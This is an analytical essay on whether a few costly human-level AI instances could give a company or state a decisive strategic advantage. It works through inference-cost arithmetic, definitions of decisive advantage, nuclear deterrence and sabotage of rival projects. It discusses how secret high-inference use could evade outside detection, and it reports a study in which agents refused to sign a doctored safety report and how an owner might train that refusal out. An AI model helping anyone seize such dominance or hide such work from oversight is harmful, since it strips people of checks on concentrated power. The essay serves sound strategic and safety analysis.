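# Could a few expensive human-level AI instances give a decisive strategic advantage?

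## Why the first human-level AI might exist in only a few copies

A human-level AI system does the cognitive work of a skilled professional about as well as that person does. The first such systems might cost so much to run that their owner could keep only a handful working at once. Most writing about the arrival of human-level AI assumes instead that a company will build such a system and run millions of copies, enough to transform an economy or an army.

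Could the owner of a few human-level AIs overpower every rival by putting them to work on war planning, intelligence analysis, hacking or weapons research, or would that take millions of copies? The owner would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to achieve complete world domination. Few authors have addressed this exact question. Most of the relevant arguments concern either superhuman AI or enormous numbers of copies, so applying them to a few human-level systems takes some care.

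A good deal depends on how few "a few" is, and that is mostly arithmetic.

### Models, instances and inference compute

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. Developers find those numbers through training, which for a leading model occupies a vast number of chips for months. An instance is one running copy of the trained model, working on its own task. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but the chip time each instance uses to produce text costs money. This is called inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations or in tokens, the word fragments (about three quarters of an English word each) that a model reads and writes.

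In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the senior Oxford researcher Toby Ord compared training an AI to sending an employee through school and university. He compared inference to the time the employee then gets for each job, such as 10, 100 or 1,000 minutes to write a client's report. More of either tends to produce a better report, but the employer pays for the schooling once and for the working time on every job.

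"Human-level" can mean as good as a median professional, such as an ordinarily competent analyst or programmer, as good as a top expert, such as the best codebreaker a government employs, or expert in every field at once, which no human has ever been. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", he clearly meant something well above the median professional. Here, the term without a qualifier means only a skilled professional. The choice of meaning matters a lot when there are only a few copies. Five copies of a competent analyst add almost nothing, because any government can hire five more analysts next week. It is much harder to value five copies of a system that is the world's best at codebreaking, virology and logistics.

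Real systems don't fit any of these readings neatly, because they are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Ord therefore considers each job separately and asks whether the first system that can do it better than people costs more or less than the wage for that job.

### Ord's argument from inference scaling

People usually expect millions of copies because training a leading model takes so many chips. When training ends, the same chips can run a huge number of instances, which Amodei estimates at "millions". The owner of a human-level model would therefore have a workforce the size of a country's as soon as the model was ready.

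Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, accepts that picture except for where the ability comes from. For years developers had improved their models mainly through more pre-training, the first and largest part of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By late 2024 there were reports from the leading companies that more pre-training was bringing smaller gains than before, perhaps because good text was running out. At about the same time OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out long workings before it answers. Its scores on a hard mathematics test rose as OpenAI let it use more inference compute per question. Ord cites a rough estimate that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute.

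If a developer reaches some level of ability by using 100 times as much inference compute, the model needs that extra compute for every task. The same chips can therefore initially run only 1% as many copies as they could of an equally able model that got there through pre-training. The cost of using the model also rises, by up to ten times for each tenfold increase in inference. If progress had kept coming from pre-training, human-level AI might well have cost far less than human wages when it arrived, and its owner could have spent the profits on more chips to run more copies. With inference scaling, Ord thinks human-level AI may initially cost more than the people it matches.

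How large could the factor get? The essay's first version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which came out through a research organisation of that name, has a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

To match a model with 100 times the pre-training (two orders of magnitude) without more training, a developer needs 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9, orders of magnitude more inference, roughly a factor of 700. Matching 10,000 times the pre-training takes 5.7 orders, a factor of about 500,000. Part of this increase is offset because the bigger model would use more compute per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, a common assumption, the bigger model uses 100 times as much per token. The smaller model then needs about 5,000 times as much inference compute as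 the bigger one.

That is similar to the figure Ord used with 80,000 Hours. He supposed that a transformative model needs two more jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each taking about 100 times the compute. If both jumps have to come from inference, every use costs 10,000 times more. An hour of human-level work that might have cost $1 would instead cost $10,000, and the world would hardly change at first.

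Ord adds in a footnote that it might be better to think of such systems as slow rather than few. Amodei puts current models at 10 to 100 times human speed. If one of these models uses a hundred times more inference to reason for longer, it works at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. Whether the systems are few or slow, their owner gets the same number of human-days of work each day.

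There is an exception, and for strategy it may matter more than the rule. Ord raises it while discussing theft. High running costs make stolen weights much less attractive to anyone who wants to use the model on a large scale, since the thief still has to pay for the inference. They do little to discourage a thief who needs excellent performance on a small number of tasks, and Ord's example is information for acquiring chemical or biological weapons. A general staff with one war plan to write, or an agency with one cipher to break, would be in much the same position. (Those two examples are not Ord's.)

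Ord points out most of the argument's weaknesses. A developer can't simply multiply a model's compute by a million. Models become incoherent over very long chains of reasoning unless their developers do a lot of extra training, and the gains often flatten out after a few orders of magnitude. The gains are also largest where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The biggest scale-up in Ord's essays is OpenAI's o3, which in one demonstration used 10,000 times the compute of o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. A preview version of o3 wrote about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that Ord's ten-year-old child can do in a couple of minutes. A millionfold increase would be a hundred times larger than this precedent, and would still have to produce something useful.

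A deeper problem is that developers can spend the extra inference during training. They let a model work at length on many problems, keep the best answers, and train a new model to produce answers of that quality without the long work. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, became superhuman this way. A search through thousands of possible continuations improved on the model's first guesses, the next model learned to make the improved guesses without the search, and the cycle repeated. A company that does this pays for the extra inference once, during training, and can then run a model with at least some of the added ability at an ordinary cost. Ord finds the overall consequences of this route harder to predict, but it seems fairly clear that it would let developers run more copies.

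### Counting human-equivalents

Every estimate of the number of copies comes from one division:

available compute ÷ compute per human-equivalent = number of human-equivalents

A human-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one full-time skilled person. It is a more useful unit than the instance, because instances vary in speed and can run for longer hours than people work. An instance that runs without pause works 168 hours a week, compared with an employee's 40, so on hours alone it is worth about four human-equivalents.

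Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips used to train it. He assumed that training took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, which implies chips capable of 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹² operations per token, those chips can produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson counted ten tokens a second as one person's output, which gives 300,000 copies. He expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, assuming each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the one before.

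*Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a higher estimate of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, mostly because it assumes that the cost of running a model stays flat while the stock of chips grows. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes millions of instances running at 10 to 100 times human speed, which multiplies out to tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents. Holden Karnofsky had already discussed several hundred million copies in 2022.

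These figures all assume that a human-level model would need about as little compute to run, relative to its training, as the models of the time. But Davidson noted in his 2023 report on the speed of AI takeoff that the first AI able to do every task might need so much compute per worker that the AI workforce would start out smaller than the human one. Ord made a similar argument two years later.

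Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, made a more careful attempt in October 2025. It asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could field with GPT-5, counting only the tasks that GPT-5 could already do. For the top of the fraction it needed OpenAI's daily output in tokens, and it came at that from two sides:

- OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running models, good for some 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is between 10 and 100 trillion tokens.
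- ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter more for customers who connect their own software, that is 20 trillion.

Epoch settled on a median of 19 trillion.

The denominator, the number of tokens in a day of human work, is hard to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. If one GPT-5 token is worth one token of human thought, OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. Epoch also made an estimate from GPT-5's token use. On software tasks that take a person an hour, from tests by the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens. That is 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave Epoch an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

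An older method divides the chips' operations per second by the number a human brain performs. If the brain performs 10¹⁵, a popular guess, the same chips support only about 100,000 workers. These two defensible methods differ by a factor of 70, even before accounting for reasoning that uses a lot of compute, which suggests that all of these numbers are quite uncertain.

More recent estimates are larger because there are more chips. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply, to estimate how many agents the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run. They estimated that it could run tens to hundreds of millions at once on the most capable models of the day, equal in working hours to about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That estimate covers the whole world's supply, which no single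 company owns. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 predictions from April 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute. That projection was for superintelligent AI, so it gives only an indication of scale for human-level systems.

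### How expensive "a few" would have to be

All of these estimates imply far more than a few copies. For only a few to exist, each human-equivalent would have to use more compute. We can calculate how much more from Epoch's figures of 19 trillion tokens a day and 0.8 to 8 million tokens per worker, if we assume that human-level performance needs some multiple of the tokens per worker. Epoch also estimates that, at $10 per million tokens, GPT-5 does an hour's worth of human work for $1 to $10, and this cost would rise by the same multiple.

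| Cost penalty | Human-equivalents on OpenAI's 2025 chips | Price of one human-hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.4 to 24 million | $1 to $10 |
| 100 | 24,000 to 240,000 | $100 to $1,000 |
| 10,000 | 240 to 2,400 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 2 to 24 | $1 million to $10 million |

(The larger number of workers goes with the lower price.)

The table shows that even if Ord is right that the first human-level systems will cost more than human labour, their owner could still run many copies. Epoch puts a software engineer at $50 to $100 an hour. At $100 an hour, an engineer costs $800 a day. At $10 per million tokens, 19 trillion tokens a day are worth $190 million, so when the AI costs as much as the engineer, its owner can run about 240,000 human-equivalents. The price would have to rise another 10,000-fold, to $1 million an hour, to reduce that workforce to two dozen.

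In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord mentioned a price of $1 million an hour, though as a hypothetical and for superhuman AI. He suggested that a six-hour demonstration before the United Nations General Assembly might be worth $6 million. Running one such instance for all 8,760 hours of a year would cost about $8.8 billion. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure had reached nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Anthropic stopped all training, stopped serving customers and spent the whole sum on $1-million-an-hour instances, it could run four or five of them. At $10,000 an hour, it could run more than 450, which together would work as many hours as about 1,900 employees.

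Observed prices are far lower. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord took hourly costs from a METR chart that plots cost against the length of task an agent completes half the time. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. The agents, each at its most economical task length, ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 went from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 on 90-minute tasks, for work that fails half the time. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially, but that trend is disputed, his sample was small, and he suspected that METR's provisional prices for the OpenAI models were several times too high. These doubts hardly matter here, because $1 million an hour is almost 3,000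 times the highest price on the chart.

Devoting more compute to running the AI would not help much. Epoch estimated that about 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference, so an owner who gave up training would have a bit more than twice as many workers. An owner who somehow took over the rest of the industry's chips might gain another factor of roughly ten. Both gains are small compared with a penalty of 10,000 or a million.

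Speed, which Ord remarks on, becomes a real constraint at this extreme. If a model that works at 10 to 100 times human speed had to write a million times as much per task, one token after another, a job that takes a person an hour would take it roughly one to eleven years, which is too slow for planning a war. A millionfold increase in work per task is only usable if most of the extra work happens in parallel, with many streams working on the same problem and some method of choosing among the results. The "single instance" is then really a data centre assigned to one task, so the number of copies is not very informative, though human-equivalents still work as a unit.

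For a leading company using all its chips to run literally only a few copies, the penalty would have to be about a million relative to GPT-5's level of token use, and higher still with the larger stock of chips of 2026 and 2027. That seems unlikely for an ordinary skilled professional's work, since models already do much of it for a few dollars an hour. It is less unlikely for a top expert, or for an expert in every field at once, where developers might have to combine an enormous model with long reasoning and thousands of parallel attempts. The more natural reading of Ord's scenario is hundreds or thousands of human-equivalents, at a penalty of around 10,000.

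### How scarce the best models of late 2026 are

The most capable public models are not scarce in this sense. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to selected organisations. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access within days to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, and to developers through its own service and those of Microsoft and Amazon. The newsletter Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens testing the model in early access. At GPT-5's rate of use, that is 2,500 to 25,000 working days, or roughly ten to a hundred years of one person's work.

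This abundance has continued even though each task now uses much more inference. Quartz (2026) reported that researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that coding agents use about 1,000 times more tokens than ordinary chat and code reasoning. Improvements in chips and software have offset much of this increase, and the price of a given level of performance keeps falling.

Compute is still scarce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens was apparently growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it limited access to a small number of companies, citing the danger of the model's hacking abilities. *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, a commentary in the business newsletter Stratechery, suggested that Anthropic was also motivated by a shortage of chips, since serving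 Mythos would take chips away from its existing customers. Such scarcity can restrict a capability to a few users for a while, but it does not mean that only a few instances can run.

The evidence is mixed on whether these models count as human-level. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which matches or exceeds a top expert's performance. Yet when Epoch AI tried GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and four other models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee. The first system to pass a test like that on all kinds of tasks may still need an extraordinary amount of inference compute, so the first fully human-level model could be expensive to run even though today's models are abundant.

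An owner can also create a few copies on purpose, even without a millionfold penalty on all its inference. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he worried most about a company, or the government of the country it is in, applying an extreme amount of inference to an important internal task while the public used the ordinary version. He and his interviewer were discussing superhuman systems, but the same arithmetic applies to human-level ones. He also thought that outsiders might miss it, since one user with a million times the normal inference consumes only as much as a million normal users. With Epoch's figure of 7 million digital workers, a company could set aside 1% of its capacity, accept a 10,000-fold penalty on it, and run seven extremely expensive human-equivalents while the other 99% kept serving customers.

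## What makes a strategic advantage decisive

Seven very expensive human-level AI instances would be useful to whoever ran them, but world domination takes far more, and some of the phrases in use could describe either level of advantage. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz, writing on LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Amodei and Aschenbrenner may well mean the same thing as Bostrom, but a state can have robust military superiority and still be unable to make its rivals do very much.

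### Bostrom's definition and Pimpale's test

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means an advantage, technological or otherwise, that is enough for world domination. Bostrom was mainly thinking of a project whose AI goes from human level to far beyond it before rivals can follow.

The project could use its advantage to create a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would be a singleton. The advantage is only an ability, so a project could have it and never create a singleton.

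Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a test that is easier to apply. Under this test, an actor has a decisive advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to develop more.

This test is stricter than Bostrom's definition in one way, because an ability that the owner would never use doesn't count. Pimpale's example is a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might use it and a democracy would not, so it could give the group a decisive advantage but not the democracy. The test is looser in another way, because the owner only has to keep everyone else behind, not govern them. Pimpale argues that world domination would follow eventually. Even a treaty could meet the test if it put advanced AI into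 one joint project and punished defectors harshly enough.

### Lesser advantages

Being much stronger than an opponent is often not decisive. Mateusz gives the examples of Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far more powerful but still failed to get the governments it wanted. A starker case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently resisted contact. A modern army could presumably take the island, but doing so would be morally unacceptable and would gain it nothing.

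Whether a lead is decisive depends on the size of the gap in capabilities. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the United States would not become supreme just by reaching superintelligence a week before China.

Whether a few human-level instances could "do it" depends heavily on which of these things "it" is. These are first guesses:

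| Advantage | What the owner gets | Could a few instances supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary lead | Something rivals will also have in months or years | Yes, one good result is enough |
| Superiority in one domain | For example, the ability to read a rival's coded messages | Plausibly, if one discovery opens up the whole domain |
| Better bargaining position | Larger concessions from rivals | Plausibly, if the owner can show rivals something that worries them |
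| Victory in one war | The defeat of one enemy, perhaps at heavy cost | Perhaps, for a state whose forces could nearly win anyway |
| Pimpale's test | A permanent halt to rivals' progress | Doubtful, since it has to work on every serious rival |
| Bostrom's definition | The ability to dominate the world | Doubtful, for the same reason |

Most of the plausible stories about small numbers of AIs belong in the first three rows.

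### The American atomic monopoly

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons, which provides some evidence of how much advantage such a monopoly gives.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, but did not go to war to preserve it. As Pimpale recounts, both sides knew the monopoly would be short, because the Soviet Union had its own programme and its spies were supplying it with American data. Several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war. According to Bostrom, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann also advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The idea never went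 beyond a strategy exercise. In 1946 the United States also tried diplomacy with the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it.

Part of the explanation is that the United States had very few nuclear bombs. It had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to figures the government later declassified. There were no intercontinental missiles either, so bombers would have had to get through Soviet air defences. In a discussion of the case in Katja Grace's online reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader thought that a ruthless United States could have won by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a huge amount of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany, and that losing a few more cities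 would have given Stalin a reason to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can check this informal alternate history, but the second reader's scepticism seems right for at least the first few years.

American leaders also didn't want to do it. Bostrom lists reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive advantage, including risk aversion, moral constraints and uncertainty about the outcome. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953 while the Soviet ability to hit back was still weak, objected to the death toll: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

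Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage during its nuclear monopoly, or been in a position to get one. It had none by Pimpale's test, because it lacked the political will. Its physical ability is also doubtful, because that ability grew with the stockpile, and the monopoly was nearly over by the time the stockpile was large.

Production is the obstacle for a few AI instances. Los Alamos gathered many of the world's best physicists, and they succeeded in designing an atomic bomb. But threatening a whole country with defeat still required hundreds of bombs and a fleet of bombers, which took factories years to build.

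### Second strikes

Anyone seeking dominance today faces a harder problem than Truman did, because their main rivals have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit this capability with a central role in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, since either country could expect to be destroyed in return if it attacked. States protect the capability by spreading their weapons across submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores.

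An attacker could try to defeat a nuclear deterrent by destroying the weapons, cutting them off from the leaders who would order their use, or blocking the missiles in flight. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is unlikely to make any of these methods reliable. He defines AI broadly, from current language models to superintelligence. If he is right about superintelligence, a few human-level instances are even less likely to make these methods reliable.

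To destroy the weapons, an attacker has to find and hit all the submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps have to work, and nobody can rehearse them under real conditions. The defender can make this harder by using decoys or by choosing positions at random, which no attacker can predict, however intelligent. Fearon relays a suggestion that if sensors ever made the oceans transparent, the great powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

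Some arithmetic (not Fearon's) shows how hard it is to destroy every target. Suppose the defender has 200 separate targets and the attacker destroys each with 99% probability, independently. On average two survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Raising that chance to 90% requires a success rate of 99.95% per target. Better analysis can help find the targets. It can't make each missile more reliable, but firing several at each target would help. Real failures are also not independent, since one wrong assumption about where submarines patrol could spare many of them at once.

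Cutting off command looks more promising for a small number of very good hackers. A state whose leaders are dead or whose communications are down may be unable to order retaliation. Fearon argues that this damage is temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. Defenders can also isolate their systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. More alarmingly, they can adopt automated systems such as the Soviet "Dead Hand", which *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes as helping to ensure retaliation after a first strike has crippled command. Such a system becomes more attractive the more a state fears losing its command network, but it could cause a launch by mistake.

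Blocking the missiles seems hardest. Fearon points to hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably and to decoys that overwhelm the defence. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered by underwater drone or smuggled in.

Fearon's best example is North Korea. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, and a determined major power could have overrun it before it had nuclear weapons. Its arsenal now makes it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, though superior in everything else, has not even persuaded it to stop building more bombs. If overwhelming wealth and firepower don't allow the United States to dominate North Korea, it is hard to see how a better war plan would.

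Pimpale mentions some ways around deterrence that don't require much AI or depend on finding submarines. The victim's leaders might be unwilling to retaliate, the attacker might shelter its population, or the attacker might be a dictator who doesn't care how many citizens die.

### The best case on the other side

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could change the nuclear balance. A successful first strike could begin and end a great-power war within hours, leaving the victim at the attacker's mercy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that AI-based intelligence work could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines. They also think autonomous weapons might disable command systems especially quickly. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* concedes that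 undermining mutual assured destruction is "a high bar" but describes several ways a state with superintelligence might do it.

The strongest reply to Fearon is probably that most of Fearon's countermeasures take time to build, and a defender has to know that it needs them. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike if the defender's forces stay as they are. Suppose a few expert-level instances found a way to pick out submarines in sonar recordings that a navy already had. That discovery could matter more than a million competent analysts, because it would need no new sensors or missiles and the navy could act on it before the other side moved any of its submarines.

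The owner would still risk losing its cities if a disarming strike failed, and nobody can test such a strike in advance. Fearon guesses that few leaders would ever think one worth the risk. The discovery would also have to work against mobile launchers and bombers, and there are nine nuclear-armed states, so a method that worked against one navy would not be enough.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review both sides in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and find the effects very hard to predict. They write that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning about superintelligence, but it hardly applies to human-level AI. Military planners have long studied how to disarm a nuclear rival, and a few more planners of the same quality are unlikely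 to find what the rest missed. A system that was expert in every relevant field at once would be more likely to find it.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours (2026) that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, but they expect it could bring arms races, riskier deployments and dangerously short response times. A few human-level AI instances could contribute to all three without giving their owner control over the result.

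### Sabotage before the advantage matures

Rivals may also act long before anyone is ready to strike. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence would threaten the survival of other states, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody, so rivals have a strong reason to stop the project. Rivals could do this in ways ranging from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Pimpale agrees that frontier AI development is currently quite vulnerable to both. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that no state will dare to make an outright bid for dominance, and they call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

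Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a rival's decisive advantage has led to preventive wars before, but they give several reasons to doubt that states would attack to stop a rival's AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. On the other hand, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state would be more likely to take that risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, adds that China might prefer to let the Americans develop superintelligence first and then copy the results.

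A small, quiet use of AI would escape much of this. The sabotage argument concerns a race for superintelligence, with huge training runs that a rival can notice and interrupt. An owner who sets aside a few human-level instances is using a model that already exists. Even at a million times the normal inference, the work can hide among ordinary customers' traffic, as Ord observed. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that signals visible from outside could show on their own whether computing power is serving civilian or military purposes. Secrets might also be easier to keep. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, whereas Bostrom points out that an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. (The people who run the data centre are another matter.)

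But secrecy limits how a capability can be used. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which work even when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which rivals can neutralise once they find out. A nuclear arsenal is public, so its owner can get results by threatening to use it. The owner of a covert capability can't threaten anyone without giving it away, and has to use it to get any benefit. A government that had secretly found a flaw in a rival's command network would therefore have to either reveal the flaw, which the rival could then fix, or risk everything on an attack it had never tried. Even demonstrating the flaw on a minor target would show the rival where to look.

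The secrecy also tends to end when plans are carried out. A new weapon has to be built and tested, and a war plan requires moving troops. Cyber operations are the main exception, since little has to be visible before the attack. Rivals who can't see what a data centre is doing may not assume it is harmless. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter more for stability than its real capabilities, so a rumour about a secret project could provoke an attack.

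### Three questions to ask of any proposed route

1. Over whom? The advantage has to hold against everyone who could stop the owner, including every state with a secure second strike. If the owner is a company, that also includes its own government.
2. For how long? The owner needs enough time to turn a lead into lasting control. Four years of atomic monopoly were too few for the United States, given how slowly it could build bombs and how little it wanted to use them. A few days might do for an owner who already had the forces in place and was willing to use them.
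3. Against what reply? Rivals can sabotage the project early, change their defences once they learn of it, or retaliate with whatever weapons survive. The owner must be able to prevent these replies, or be willing to live with the damage.

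## When better minds can replace more minds

The simplest argument against a decisive strategic advantage from a few human-level instances treats them as new hires:

1. A few human-level instances do the work of a few skilled people.
2. Every great power already employs thousands of skilled people on war planning, intelligence, hacking and weapons research.
3. Adding a few people to thousands changes little.
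4. Therefore a few instances change little.

The United States and China almost certainly have thousands of such people. A company or a small state may not, and ten good military planners might double its planning staff, but it would start much further from dominating anyone. The argument's weaker assumptions are that an instance is just another employee and that a few workers never matter among thousands.

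### How an instance differs from a new hire

An instance might match a skilled professional on average and still be a very different kind of worker. Of these differences, its longer working week matters least, because counting instances in human-equivalents already accounts for it.

Breadth of knowledge matters more. Suppose a problem requires underwater acoustics, statistics and fluent Russian. A navy can bring together three specialists, but the solution may depend on a detail that none of them thinks to mention. An instance that is merely competent in all three fields doesn't need anyone else to mention it. A single AI agent (an instance that works through many steps using tools) also keeps what it learns about a problem in one memory, while a team has to compress it into messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting loss a "coordination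 tax".

*Silo-Bench* (2026) measured this loss by dividing the information for a problem among several agents and comparing their success rate with that of one agent that had all of it. Pairs of agents lost 15 to 49% of the single agent's performance. On the harder problems, teams of 50 lost 80 to 100%. Human colleagues who have worked together for years also lose some performance, but probably less than this.

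The owner can also copy the best performer, but this is only a small advantage when there are few instances. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 10,000 experts is on average 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the tenth best is 3.1 above it. An organisation with 10,000 experts therefore already has ten people almost as good as its best. Copying becomes important when the owner wants thousands of top performers, which is an argument for mass deployment.

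For a secret project, the right comparison may be with the number of people the leader trusts, not with 10,000. A leader planning something that most officials would leak or refuse to join can use only those trusted people. If there are a dozen of them, ten instances almost double the staff.

This assumes that the instances are loyal. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of up to eight specialists under a chief executive. They then tested whether the agents would sign a doctored safety report when their employer wanted them to. At every stage of training, at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused, and at the last stage 53% also reported the matter to the regulator. An owner who wanted more obedient instances would have to train this behaviour out of them, which takes skilled people who are willing to do it.

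So the instances are similar to new hires in quantity but differ in kind. The value of that difference depends on how a task turns work into results.

### Additive tasks

In an additive task, such as translating intercepted messages or searching satellite photographs for missile launchers, total output is roughly the sum of what each worker produces. Adding ten workers to 10,000 raises output by 0.1%. If each of the ten did the work of ten people, they would raise it by only 1%.

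The "few more experts" argument is right about additive tasks, which make up a large part of the daily work of armies and intelligence agencies.

### Best-attempt tasks

In a best-attempt task, only the best attempt counts. A navy that wants a better way to filter sonar recordings can ask many engineers for designs, test them all on old recordings, and use the best one.

Suppose the quality of an attempt follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected quality of the best of N independent attempts is then

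μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows very slowly:

| Number of attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

For large N it is roughly √(2 ln N), although this approximation is somewhat too high at these sizes.

Going from ten attempts to a million improves the best attempt by only 3.3 standard deviations. Ten instances would match a staff of 10,000 if their average attempt were 2.3 standard deviations better than the staff's, or better than about 99% of the staff's attempts. That is a high standard, but much easier to imagine than ten workers who each do the work of a thousand.

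Instances that are only as good as the staff get no such benefit. Each of the 10,010 attempts is then equally likely to be the best, so the chance that one of the ten instances produces the best attempt is 0.1%, the same figure as in an additive task.

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this model to calculate when a few attempts that each use a lot of compute beat many that each use little. With enough compute for 200 of the smaller attempts, a method that uses ten times as much compute per attempt only has to raise the average by 0.88 standard deviations to break even.

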